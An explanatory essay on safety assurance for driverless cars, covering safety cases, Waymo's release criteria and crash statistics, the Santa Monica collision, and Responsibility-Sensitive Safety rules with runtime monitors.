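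The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, summarised its findings in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The Ministry of Defence had paid the aircraft's original manufacturers to write its safety case, which took four years. The crews and engineers who worked on the Nimrod had no part in it, and few knew that it existed. The case left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

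Haddon-Cave's report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A robotaxi company with millions of uneventful miles could easily make the same mistake. Those miles may show that the car drives well when everything works, but they include few lidar failures, so they provide little evidence that it can stop safely after one.

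Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them, but he thought the armed services should write shorter ones themselves, with the people who operate the equipment, and call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection. They reject another common complaint, that companies only write safety cases when development is over, because some companies start earlier. When a company does wait until then, the bias gets worse, because a team that finds a defeater after the company has built 500 cars has a strong reason to explain it away.

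Hawkins's remedy is to look for challenges to each level of the argument before writing the next. The robotaxi's engineers would then have to ask what could blind both the cameras and the lidar while they could still move the cameras. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies doubts from published cases, which the engineers could use as a starting list, though its usefulness is still untested. Hobbs's *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a case free of confirmation bias.

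UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor may work for the same company, and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The standard does not require the company to show the case to the public or a regulator. The assessor would probably notice a claim with no evidence, but it is much less certain that they would question the replays, which look like good evidence.

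UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case may be false. Because they draw on evidence from the road, they can reveal problems the safety case's writers did not expect. For the robotaxi, one indicator could be the time the car takes to notice a lidar fault. Wagner and Carlan call this a leading indicator, because it can warn of harm before it happens. Another could be the number of collisions during or after an emergency stop, which they call a lagging indicator. When an indicator crosses its limit, the company should investigate and, if necessary, ground the fleet.

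Lagging indicators take a long time to produce results when events are rare. A fleet of 500 robotaxis, each driving 20 hours a day, would have one lidar failure a day at the rate assumed above. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one stop in 1,000 is dangerous, the company would need about 3,000 failures in a row without a dangerous stop, which would take over eight years. By then it would have changed the software many times. Leading indicators produce results much sooner, but the company chooses them, and it can overlook the same problems in choosing them as it did in its argument. The delay is one reason companies also set criteria for each software release, as Waymo does.

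Newer methods let assessors compare a company's argument with an outside reference. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) describes a three-stage assessment that traces a developer's argument to safety cases that other experts have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, and then grades the quality of the evidence. Wagner used this method on the safety cases of several developers. The comparison should make it harder for a developer to leave out an awkward claim, but it is less likely to find a hazard that the reference case also omits. Wagner co-wrote the reference case at Edge Case Research, which also reviewed Uber's framework. Philip Koopman of the same company led the development of UL 4600. Because so few people are behind the standard, the reference case and the assessment, an error in their shared assumptions could affect all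 three.

A regulator could provide a more independent check if it had the right to read the case. Beuse and Lieu argue against making safety cases compulsory, because companies would write them to satisfy the rule and lose the benefit of examining their own work. Haddon-Cave's finding in the Nimrod case that military safety cases had become compliance exercises gives this argument some support. But a company that writes a case voluntarily can keep the weakest parts private. UN Regulation 185 nonetheless makes the safety case a legal duty. Whether that helps will depend partly on whether regulators' engineers know enough about lidars and cameras to ask if a stone that damaged one sensor also hit another.

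## Waymo's twelve criteria for releasing new software

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It keeps changing its driving software while the cars are in service, so it must repeatedly decide whether a new version is fit for release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes the twelve acceptance criteria the company uses to make that decision. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company runs the same review before it moves into a new area or introduces a new type of vehicle.

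Waymo calls its criteria, test methods and approval process its Safety Framework. In its safety case, Waymo argues that the framework is sound and that applying it consistently will keep the risk of each release acceptable. Waymo can therefore release new software without writing a new safety case each time, but a gap in the framework would affect every release.

| Group | Criteria | What Waymo examines |
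|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | What could go wrong inside the system, how someone could attack it, and whether it meets its written requirements |
| Predicted collisions | Collision avoidance testing; predicted collision risk; vulnerable road users | How often and how badly the car would crash, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving, and cars that staff have to collect |
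| Rules of the road | Rules of the road compliance | Whether the car obeys traffic law |
| Severe events | High severity assessment; conservative severity estimates | Situations that could kill or seriously injure, and the worst plausible result of each bug |
| Field monitoring | Risk management; field safety | Known problems that remain open, and new ones that appear on the road |

In the hazard analysis, engineers estimate how likely each cause of harm is and how bad the worst plausible result would be without safeguards. They add safeguards wherever the risk exceeds a target. Each written requirement has a measurable test, but a failed test does not automatically stop a release. The engineers assess the risk from the failure and track it if they rate it above "very low".

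Waymo checks compliance with traffic law by translating the rules into testable requirements, setting minimum scores for groups of situations, and measuring how often its cars break the most important rules on the road. For severe events, it lists foreseeable situations that could badly hurt someone and records how often its engineers still discover new ones. If they find several every week, the list is far from complete. They also rate each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. Under such a rule, a bug that made a car repeatedly reclassify a pedestrian, as Uber's did in Tempe, would count as serious even if the car had never hit anyone.

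After release, a field safety team watches for new problems and can suspend part or all of the service.

### Fewer collisions, more stopped cars

To predict collision risk, Waymo estimates how many collisions per million miles the new version would have at each level of severity, and compares the result with a human rate adjusted to similar driving. Real collisions are too rare to give a reliable rate for one version, so Waymo adds simulated ones. For example, if another driver swerved away from a Waymo car just in time, engineers can simulate what would have happened had that driver reacted late. Reviewers consider how certain the gap between the software and human drivers is, whether the new version does worse than earlier ones, and how it handles particular kinds of encounter. The estimate depends on how realistic the simulated road users are. If they brake sooner than real people, the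 predicted rate will be too low.

Collision avoidance testing covers dangerous situations that other people cause, such as a driver running a red light, and compares the software with a model human driver. Waymo scores these situations in groups, so a good result in one situation can offset a bad result in another from the same group.

A car can do well on all of this by stopping whenever it is in doubt. The impeded progress criterion limits how much Waymo can rely on such stops. It sets target rates for stops, slow driving and strandings, which are stops that end with staff collecting the car. Waymo looks separately at stops near fast roads, delays to other vehicles and trips the car cannot finish, and it estimates how many collisions the stops cause.

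Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, and a new software version waits longer before turning left across traffic. Predicted injury crashes fall from 0.70 to 0.60 per million miles, while improper stops rise from 40 to 90 per million miles. The fleet would then avoid 0.4 injury crashes a week but make 200 more improper stops. If one in 5,000 of those extra stops leads to an injury crash, they cancel a tenth of the benefit, and if one in 500 does, they cancel all of it. Stops near fast roads need their own target because drivers there have less time to react to a stationary car.

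Waymo's comparison with human drivers misses some of the harm from needless stops. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data also leave out untouched vehicles. If a driver swerves around a stationary robotaxi and hits a van, the comparison omits the crash. Waymo is more likely to notice such harm through its impeded progress criterion, which is a good reason to keep that criterion separate from the collision estimate.

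### Who approves a release

Three levels of Waymo staff take part in the approval. A specialist assigned to each method runs it, reports on the new version and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A safety board makes the decision and approves the targets, which Waymo sets or reconfirms before each evaluation. A separate team of safety specialists writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks that team's work for bias. This separation reduces the chance that people will excuse faults in their own work, but everyone involved works for the company that wants to release the software.

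The safety board can limit its approval. It can exclude some driving conditions, such as dense fog, or introduce the version gradually in each city. It can also cap the miles the fleet may drive and divide them between cities according to how well Waymo understands each one.

A mileage cap limits the harm if the predicted crash rate is too low. Suppose Waymo predicts 0.02 serious-injury crashes per million miles and caps the release at 10 million miles, so it expects 0.2 such crashes. If the true rate is ten times higher, the expected number is two, compared with ten if the fleet drove 50 million miles before anyone noticed.

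Gradual rollout works best for faults that show up often. If the version that waits longer at left turns goes first to 100 cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week, the cars will make about nine improper stops in the first week instead of four. They will very probably have no injury crash that week with either version. A few weeks of this driving could reveal that the software stops too often, but not that it has become slightly more dangerous.

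### No published targets and no automatic veto

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. They argue that the industry and regulators should agree first on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. This is a reasonable argument against a common pass mark now. One company may count only real collisions while another includes simulated ones, so the same number could mean different things.

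That argument is weaker against Waymo publishing its own targets alongside its methods. Waymo already publishes its crash rates with pages of explanation, and it has described in other papers how it sets some targets. Without the numbers, an outsider can tell that Waymo has a target for strandings but not whether that target allows one a day or a hundred. Outsiders also cannot see whether the safety board relaxed a target before an evaluation that the software might otherwise have failed.

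Waymo also has no rule that failing a particular criterion blocks a release. Reviewers weigh the twelve results together, mostly by judgement, because Waymo does not think anyone can yet combine such different risks into a single number. But Favarò and colleagues note that single events have blocked releases in the past.

This flexibility has a statistical argument in its favor. If each of twelve tests wrongly failed a sound version 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, requiring a pass on all twelve would block 46% of sound versions. Some of those versions would fix known faults, so blocking them would keep older, more dangerous software on the road.

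But flexibility also lets a company under commercial pressure treat a bad result as one signal among many. A board could explain away each failed criterion, much as Uber did with its safeguards. Waymo could set and publish firm limits for a few criteria, such as a maximum predicted rate of serious injuries, and still keep most of the flexibility.

### What the miles prove

Waymo checks its predictions against what happens after release. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Whether that is enough to check a prediction depends on how rare the predicted outcome is.

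Deaths are the rarest and most important outcome. If a fleet's true rate is *r* fatal crashes per mile and the crashes happen independently, the chance of none in *n* miles is *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* miles without a fatal crash, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at RAND, used this reasoning in 2016. To show this way that its rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

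The US rate is now between 1.1 and 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes the distance 250 to 273 million miles. Waymo's total falls in that range, but this does not prove its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, because the calculation assumes no fatal crash. A single one would raise the distance to about 400 million miles or more. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, but Waymo drove only about 50 million driverless miles in that period. Zero deaths in 50 million miles is consistent with a rate of up to 6 per 100 million, about five times the national rate.

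Since then Waymo has counted deaths within a category called "serious injury or worse", and it accepts that it has not driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes rural highways and counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, whereas a robotaxi company would count every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Counting human drivers' crashes the same way would raise the human rate and shorten the required distance.

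The test is also hard for a safe fleet to pass. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

All these figures are for software that never changes. If a release stays on the road for eight weeks and the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, that version covers 32 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be more than eight times the national rate. To reach 275 million miles on one version, Waymo would have to leave the software unchanged for over a year, without fixing any faults it found.

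Miles driven on earlier software are evidence about a new release, because most of the code, the sensors and the streets stay the same. The strength of that evidence depends on an argument that the changes have not made anything worse, which Waymo's comparison with earlier releases has to establish. An average over all releases cannot establish it. Waymo's average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be the same if the rate had been 0.60 for 240 million miles and then doubled to 1.20 for the latest 30 million. Waymo pools its releases because smaller groups give less certain results, but it also publishes the data in enough detail for researchers to examine shorter periods.

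More frequent outcomes can be tested sooner. Human drivers on comparable streets have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles by Waymo's estimate, so about 14 million miles without one would be enough to show that a version does better. One fleet could drive that far in a month. But a low injury rate on ordinary streets is weak evidence about rare faults at high speed, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

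### Waymo and human drivers

The newest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists is by its own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles, but these later figures have not been peer reviewed. The table shows the main types of crash with a reported injury.

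| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Overall, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. The second figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still large.

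The benchmark consists of all human drivers in the counties where Waymo operates, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo adjusts it towards the neighbourhoods its cars use most, and raises the number of human injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that are not reported to the police. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for measuring the effect of replacing ordinary driving. The comparison does not show that the cars are safer than a careful driver, which is the stricter standard in the draft UN rules. Waymo also cites a study it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, which found that injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for those built between 2018 and 2021.

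The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in a preprint by Teoh and colleagues. They read the report of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars, 22% met this standard or might have. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% below that of human drivers. This is close to the company's own figure, so Waymo's choice of method is less likely to explain the result.

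The two comparisons differ more on individual cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo a crash rate 35% below that of human drivers in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two count different kinds of crash, which explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars operate and human drivers crash more often. Both comparisons depend on Waymo's own mileage figures, because no federal rule requires companies to report mileage. IIHS could not calculate rates for the other companies.

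Empty cars complicate the comparison of injuries, because a robotaxi on its way to pick someone up has no occupants who could be hurt. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compared federal reports on automated vehicles with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the first figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its measure includes people outside the car, and that crashes in which an airbag went off, which do not depend on passengers, have also fallen by 82%. That is a good answer for the overall result, but it does not show how much safer a passenger is.

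Jang also found that the companies' written accounts tend to play down their cars' part in a crash. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. A language model that classified the same crashes from the written accounts reached that conclusion in only seven. Researchers who rely on these accounts to decide who hit whom, as IIHS partly did, may therefore understate how often the automated cars hit other vehicles.

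Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the advantage over human drivers is smaller there than in most other types. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Better driving software can do less to prevent being hit from behind, and a car that stops too readily could make such crashes more likely. Jang checked for signs of this. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car was standing still in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. In rear-end crashes, it was standing still less often than human-driven cars were. The data do not show that needless stops cause many rear-end crashes, but they suggest that other drivers squeeze past stationary robotaxis and sometimes hit them.

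### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, while parents were dropping off their children. She had minor injuries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo said that she had come out from behind a tall SUV and that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo added that a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph.

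The 14 mph figure comes from what Waymo called its peer-reviewed model. The description fits NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), the model driver Waymo uses in collision avoidance testing. NIEON is never drunk or distracted, so it is a more demanding benchmark than the average driver. It represents how soon such a person would react once a conflict began. Waymo has published research on estimating when a driver would react, based on when an event becomes surprising.

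The NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), confirm some of this. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph, braked, and hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. Waymo is still the only source for the impact speed and the model's result, and the investigation remained open in March 2026.

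Waymo seems to have given the model driver the same approach speed as its car and compared only when each would have braked. If both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the car needed to start only about 0.3 seconds earlier than the model driver to hit the girl at 6 mph instead of 14, which a computer could plausibly do.

But a careful driver might have been going more slowly. Assuming the model driver took one second to react, a rough calculation suggests that a driver who reacted as quickly but passed the queue at 12 mph would have stopped about 1.5 metres short of the girl. The calculation treats her position as fixed. NHTSA noted other reasons to slow down, including other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Its investigators are considering whether the car obeyed the speed limit and was as cautious as people expect near a school, according to BGR's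 *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child*.

Even if Waymo is right that its car reacted better than an attentive person would have, the car may still have been driving too fast for the street. A benchmark that starts when the child appears cannot detect this. Waymo would also need a model of how careful people drive before anything has gone wrong, including how much they slow down beside a line of cars outside a school. Slowing from 17 to 12 mph for 100 metres would have added about five seconds to the trip.

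## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a provable rule that can overrule the driving software

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules that covers how much room a car should keep before anything goes wrong, which Waymo's model of an attentive driver does not. Three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, published the rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017).

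They also wanted an alternative to counting miles. They assumed that society would accept driverless cars only if the cars caused a thousand times fewer deaths per hour than human drivers, and calculated that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to demonstrate this. A mathematical proof about a rule, by contrast, holds for any software, provided the car obeys the rule.

No rule can keep a car out of every crash. In the middle lane of a motorway, a car with others on all sides can do nothing if they close in on it. RSS therefore offers a narrower guarantee, that the car will not cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues started from the legal duty of care, the duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others, and expressed it as five rules:

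- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The last rule can override traffic law. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* gives the example of a car that swerves across a lane line to avoid an object that suddenly appears. The rules are too vague for a computer to check, so most of the work is turning them into formulas.

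### The safe following distance

Suppose a robotaxi is following a van in a single lane. In the worst case, the van's driver brakes hard just as the robotaxi is speeding up. The robotaxi takes a moment to respond, then brakes more gently than the van. To avoid hitting the van, it must have started at least this far behind:

*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *ρa*)² / (2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>max</sub>)

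If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v*<sub>r</sub> | Speed of the rear vehicle, the robotaxi | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| *v*<sub>f</sub> | Speed of the front vehicle, the van | 20 m/s |
| *ρ* | Time the robotaxi takes to respond | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Most the robotaxi may accelerate while responding | 2 m/s² |
| *b*<sub>min</sub> | Least the robotaxi will brake after responding | 4 m/s² |
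| *b*<sub>max</sub> | Most the van will brake | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the robotaxi covers before it brakes, 10.25 metres, by which time it is travelling at 21 m/s. The third term is its braking distance from that speed, 55.1 metres. The last term, which is subtracted, is the 25 metres the van needs to stop. The robotaxi therefore has to start about 40 metres behind the van, or two seconds' drive.

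Small changes in the figures make a large difference:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| The robotaxi brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22 m |
| The robotaxi takes 1.5 s to respond instead of 0.5 s | 73 m |
| The van may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45 m |
| The robotaxi treats the van as if it were standing still | 65 m |
| On snow, the robotaxi brakes at 1.5 m/s² and the van at 3 | 91 m |

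The third row adds a one-second delay, the same length as the one Uber used to filter out false alarms. A car with this delay can still satisfy RSS, but it must stay 33 metres further back.

### Merging into dense traffic

When the robotaxi joins a lane from a slip road, it needs a safe distance to the car ahead, and the rule against reckless cutting in requires it to leave a safe distance for the car behind. If the same figures apply to all three vehicles and the robotaxi is five metres long, the gap between the other two cars must be about 86 metres. If all three can brake at 6 m/s², 49 metres is enough.

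Suppose the drivers in the lane leave 30 metres between cars. The robotaxi cannot merge under either figure, so it has to wait for an unusually long gap and may have to stop at the end of the slip road. At 10 m/s the spaces it needs shrink to 33 and 23 metres, but drivers also follow more closely at that speed.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected a stricter reading of the duty of care, under which a car could change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust, because such a car would block traffic. RSS lets a car without priority pull into a junction as long as the driver with priority can stop in time.

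A robotaxi that keeps a shorter distance by relying on braking at 6 m/s² must brake that hard whenever the gap becomes too short. This is uncomfortable for passengers and gives the driver behind less time to react.

### Why a car that follows the rule does not hit the one ahead

RSS classes a situation as dangerous when the gap falls below the safe distance. The robotaxi must then carry out what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. During its response time it may do anything except accelerate faster than *a*. After that it must brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not set off until the gap is safe.

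The proof that this works is by induction. The robotaxi sets off with a safe gap and has not hit anyone yet. The proof then shows that if there has been no crash by one moment when the gap is safe, there will be none before the next. If the gap stays safe for the rest of the trip, there is no crash, because two cars cannot touch without the gap first becoming unsafe. If the gap shrinks to the limit, the robotaxi begins its proper response with exactly the distance that the formula requires, so it avoids the van even in the worst case. It then either regains a safe gap or stops and waits for one, and the same reasoning applies from there.

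The rule sets a similar safe distance sideways, with a small allowance because no car drives in a perfectly straight line. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so the proper response is to stop moving towards each other.

The robotaxi applies the rule to each nearby car separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works because none of the limits requires it to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if a car had to accelerate when another approached fast from behind, it might have to speed up and brake at the same time. RSS therefore does little to prevent the robotaxi from being hit from behind, the kind of collision in which Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smaller. Under RSS, the driver behind would be at fault, but the robotaxi's passengers could still be hurt.

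### What the proof assumes

The proof holds only if the robotaxi measures positions and speeds correctly. If its sensors place the van 50 metres away when it is 35, the robotaxi keeps going and the proof no longer applies. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes attempts to make the rules tolerate such errors.

The proof also assumes that other drivers stay within assumed limits. Suppose the van brakes at 10 m/s² when the robotaxi has allowed for only 8. If the robotaxi brakes at only the required 4 m/s², it hits the stopped van at about 6 m/s, or 14 mph. A company could avoid this by assuming the van can stop instantly, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say traffic could not flow normally at the longer following distances this would require.

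The robotaxi also needs an accurate estimate of its own braking ability. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list reasons the estimate could be wrong, including worn or overheated brakes, cold tyres, a wet road, a downhill slope and a tight bend, which uses up some of the tyres' grip. Weast worked for Intel, Mobileye's owner. The paper warns that using a single worst-case distance for every road would produce a car that few people would want to use. It suggests dividing the operational design domain into small segments, such as dry and flat or icy and sloping, each with its own proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified its segment correctly. If the van in the snow example reaches a cleared patch and brakes at 8 m/s² while the robotaxi is still on snow, the safe distance rises from 91 to 132 metres.

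Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can give too short a distance when the rear vehicle brakes harder than the one in front, because it compares only where the two come to rest. Suppose the robotaxi can brake at 8 m/s² and is following a loaded lorry that can manage only 4 m/s², both at 20 m/s. The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the robotaxi would stop well short of the lorry's final position. But while the robotaxi responds and then slows to the lorry's speed, it gets 1.9 metres closer. With any smaller gap, it would hit the lorry partway through braking. The 2017 proof assumed that the rear car brakes more gently, so the theorem is correct as stated, but a company that entered the real braking figures for each vehicle could get an unsafe answer. Koopman and colleagues added a term for these cases.

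Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to verify the rules for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other. They also proved that the distance is the shortest safe one under the rules' assumptions, because with any smaller gap some behaviour that the assumptions allow leads to a crash. A company that wants its cars to follow more closely therefore has to assume better brakes, faster responses or gentler braking by the driver ahead. Strauss and Mitsch kept the assumption that the rear car brakes more gently, so their proof does not cover the lorry. They left the sideways rules unproved, partly because a car can reverse its sideways movement without first stopping.

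Each proof covers only one type of situation, and there are a huge number of types. The original rules also don't cover reaching a destination. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) gives the example of a car that has to cross several lanes and stop at a chosen spot on the shoulder. By following RSS, the car can avoid hitting anyone, but it may never reach that spot. This is a serious limitation for a fallback, because the car may end up stopped in a traffic lane. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an extension that covers this manoeuvre. Engineers divide the manoeuvre into steps and work out what must be true before each step for the car to complete it safely and begin the next.

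### A monitor beside the planner

Nobody can prove that a large neural network will always keep a safe distance. A design called the Simplex architecture avoids the need for such a proof by using a runtime monitor. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first developed the design to test new controllers safely and to update controllers while a system was running. A complex controller does most of the driving, a simpler one that engineers can verify takes over when necessary, and the monitor decides which is in control.

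Hasuo shows how RSS fits this design. The monitor checks whether the car is keeping the safe distance, and the simple controller carries out the proper response. Suppose the robotaxi is 44 metres behind the van, both are travelling at 20 m/s, and the planning software accelerates at 2 m/s². After about a third of a second the gap has hardly changed, but the safe distance has risen from 40 to 44 metres because the robotaxi has sped up. The monitor switches control to the simple controller, which brakes.

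Once the robotaxi has slowed a little, the gap is safe again and the monitor can return control to the planner. If it did so immediately, the planner might accelerate and the car could alternate between speeding up and braking every second or so. Engineers can prevent this with a stricter condition for switching back, such as requiring the gap to stay five metres longer than the safe distance for two seconds. The cautious controller then drives for longer, and the robotaxi drops further behind the van.

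The monitor also has to switch to the simple controller early enough. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews methods that predict only one control period ahead, a fraction of a second, and switch if the car would leave the region from which the simple controller can recover. These methods need little computing power, but if engineers draw that region too narrowly, the monitor will intervene more often than necessary.

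A company can change its planner without repeating the proof for the monitor and the simple controller. That would help a company like Waymo, which updates its software often, but only in situations the rules cover. Hasuo notes that in other situations the complex controller operates on a best-effort basis.

A monitor can also make the same mistakes as the planner. In the Tempe crash, a monitor that used Uber's tracking data would have mispredicted Elaine Herzberg's path just as the planner did, whereas Volvo's emergency braking had its own radar.

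### Collisions prevented and needless braking

A monitor that enforces a 40-metre gap will often brake when no crash is likely. If the robotaxi in the first example could brake as hard as the van, it could avoid a crash from 13 metres behind, but the monitor would still make it brake at 30 metres. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test situations for driving software, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative and replaces them with a version based on physical limits.

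*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation experiment that added a monitor to TransFuser v6, a neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. The monitor checks each command against five rules, covering obstacles, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering. If a command breaks a rule, the monitor replaces it with the closest permitted one, to leave the network as much control as possible. With the monitor, the success rate rose by 15% and safety-critical collisions fell by up to 53%.

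Those figures are for all five rules together, so they do not isolate the effect of the RSS-style distance. The formula also differs slightly from the RSS one because it leaves out acceleration during the response time. With the figures above, it gives 35 metres instead of 40. The monitor compensates by cutting the throttle when an obstacle on the car's path is not clearly pulling away, but the 2017 proof does not automatically apply to this version.

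To reduce needless braking, the monitor considers only obstacles close to the path the network plans to take. If it checked a fixed area ahead, it would brake for cars parked at the kerb and for oncoming traffic on bends. When the network is steering around an obstacle, the monitor narrows the area it checks to avoid blocking the manoeuvre. It also brakes for solid objects that the radar detects even if the network cannot classify them, which Uber's software could not do reliably. Because the monitor relies on the network's planned path, it may miss an obstacle if the car does not follow that path.

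The headline figures do not include how often the monitor braked unnecessarily. Driving scores usually combine distance completed with penalties for collisions, so a large fall in collisions should have raised the network's overall score, but the score did not change. The monitor may have worsened another part of the car's driving, for example by leaving more routes unfinished, though the unchanged score suggests that it did not make the car much more hesitant.

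Simulations can also make the simple controller look better than it would be on the road. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) tests a Simplex monitor with a driving model that takes instructions in words, such as "turn left". The monitor checks whether the model's planned path matches the instruction, and if it doesn't, a rule-based controller takes over. That controller uses the simulator's exact record of where every road user is, whereas a real car would have to rely on its sensors.

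### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that regulation should set reasonable values for braking and response times, because these determine what drivers may assume about one another. The closest thing to such regulation is IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE (2022) published in April 2022 and has since amended. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving must consider. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes it as technology-neutral, so a company can use a model other than RSS. According to the overview, the standard covers what experience makes "reasonably foreseeable", rather than the possibility that people could jump into the road at any moment.

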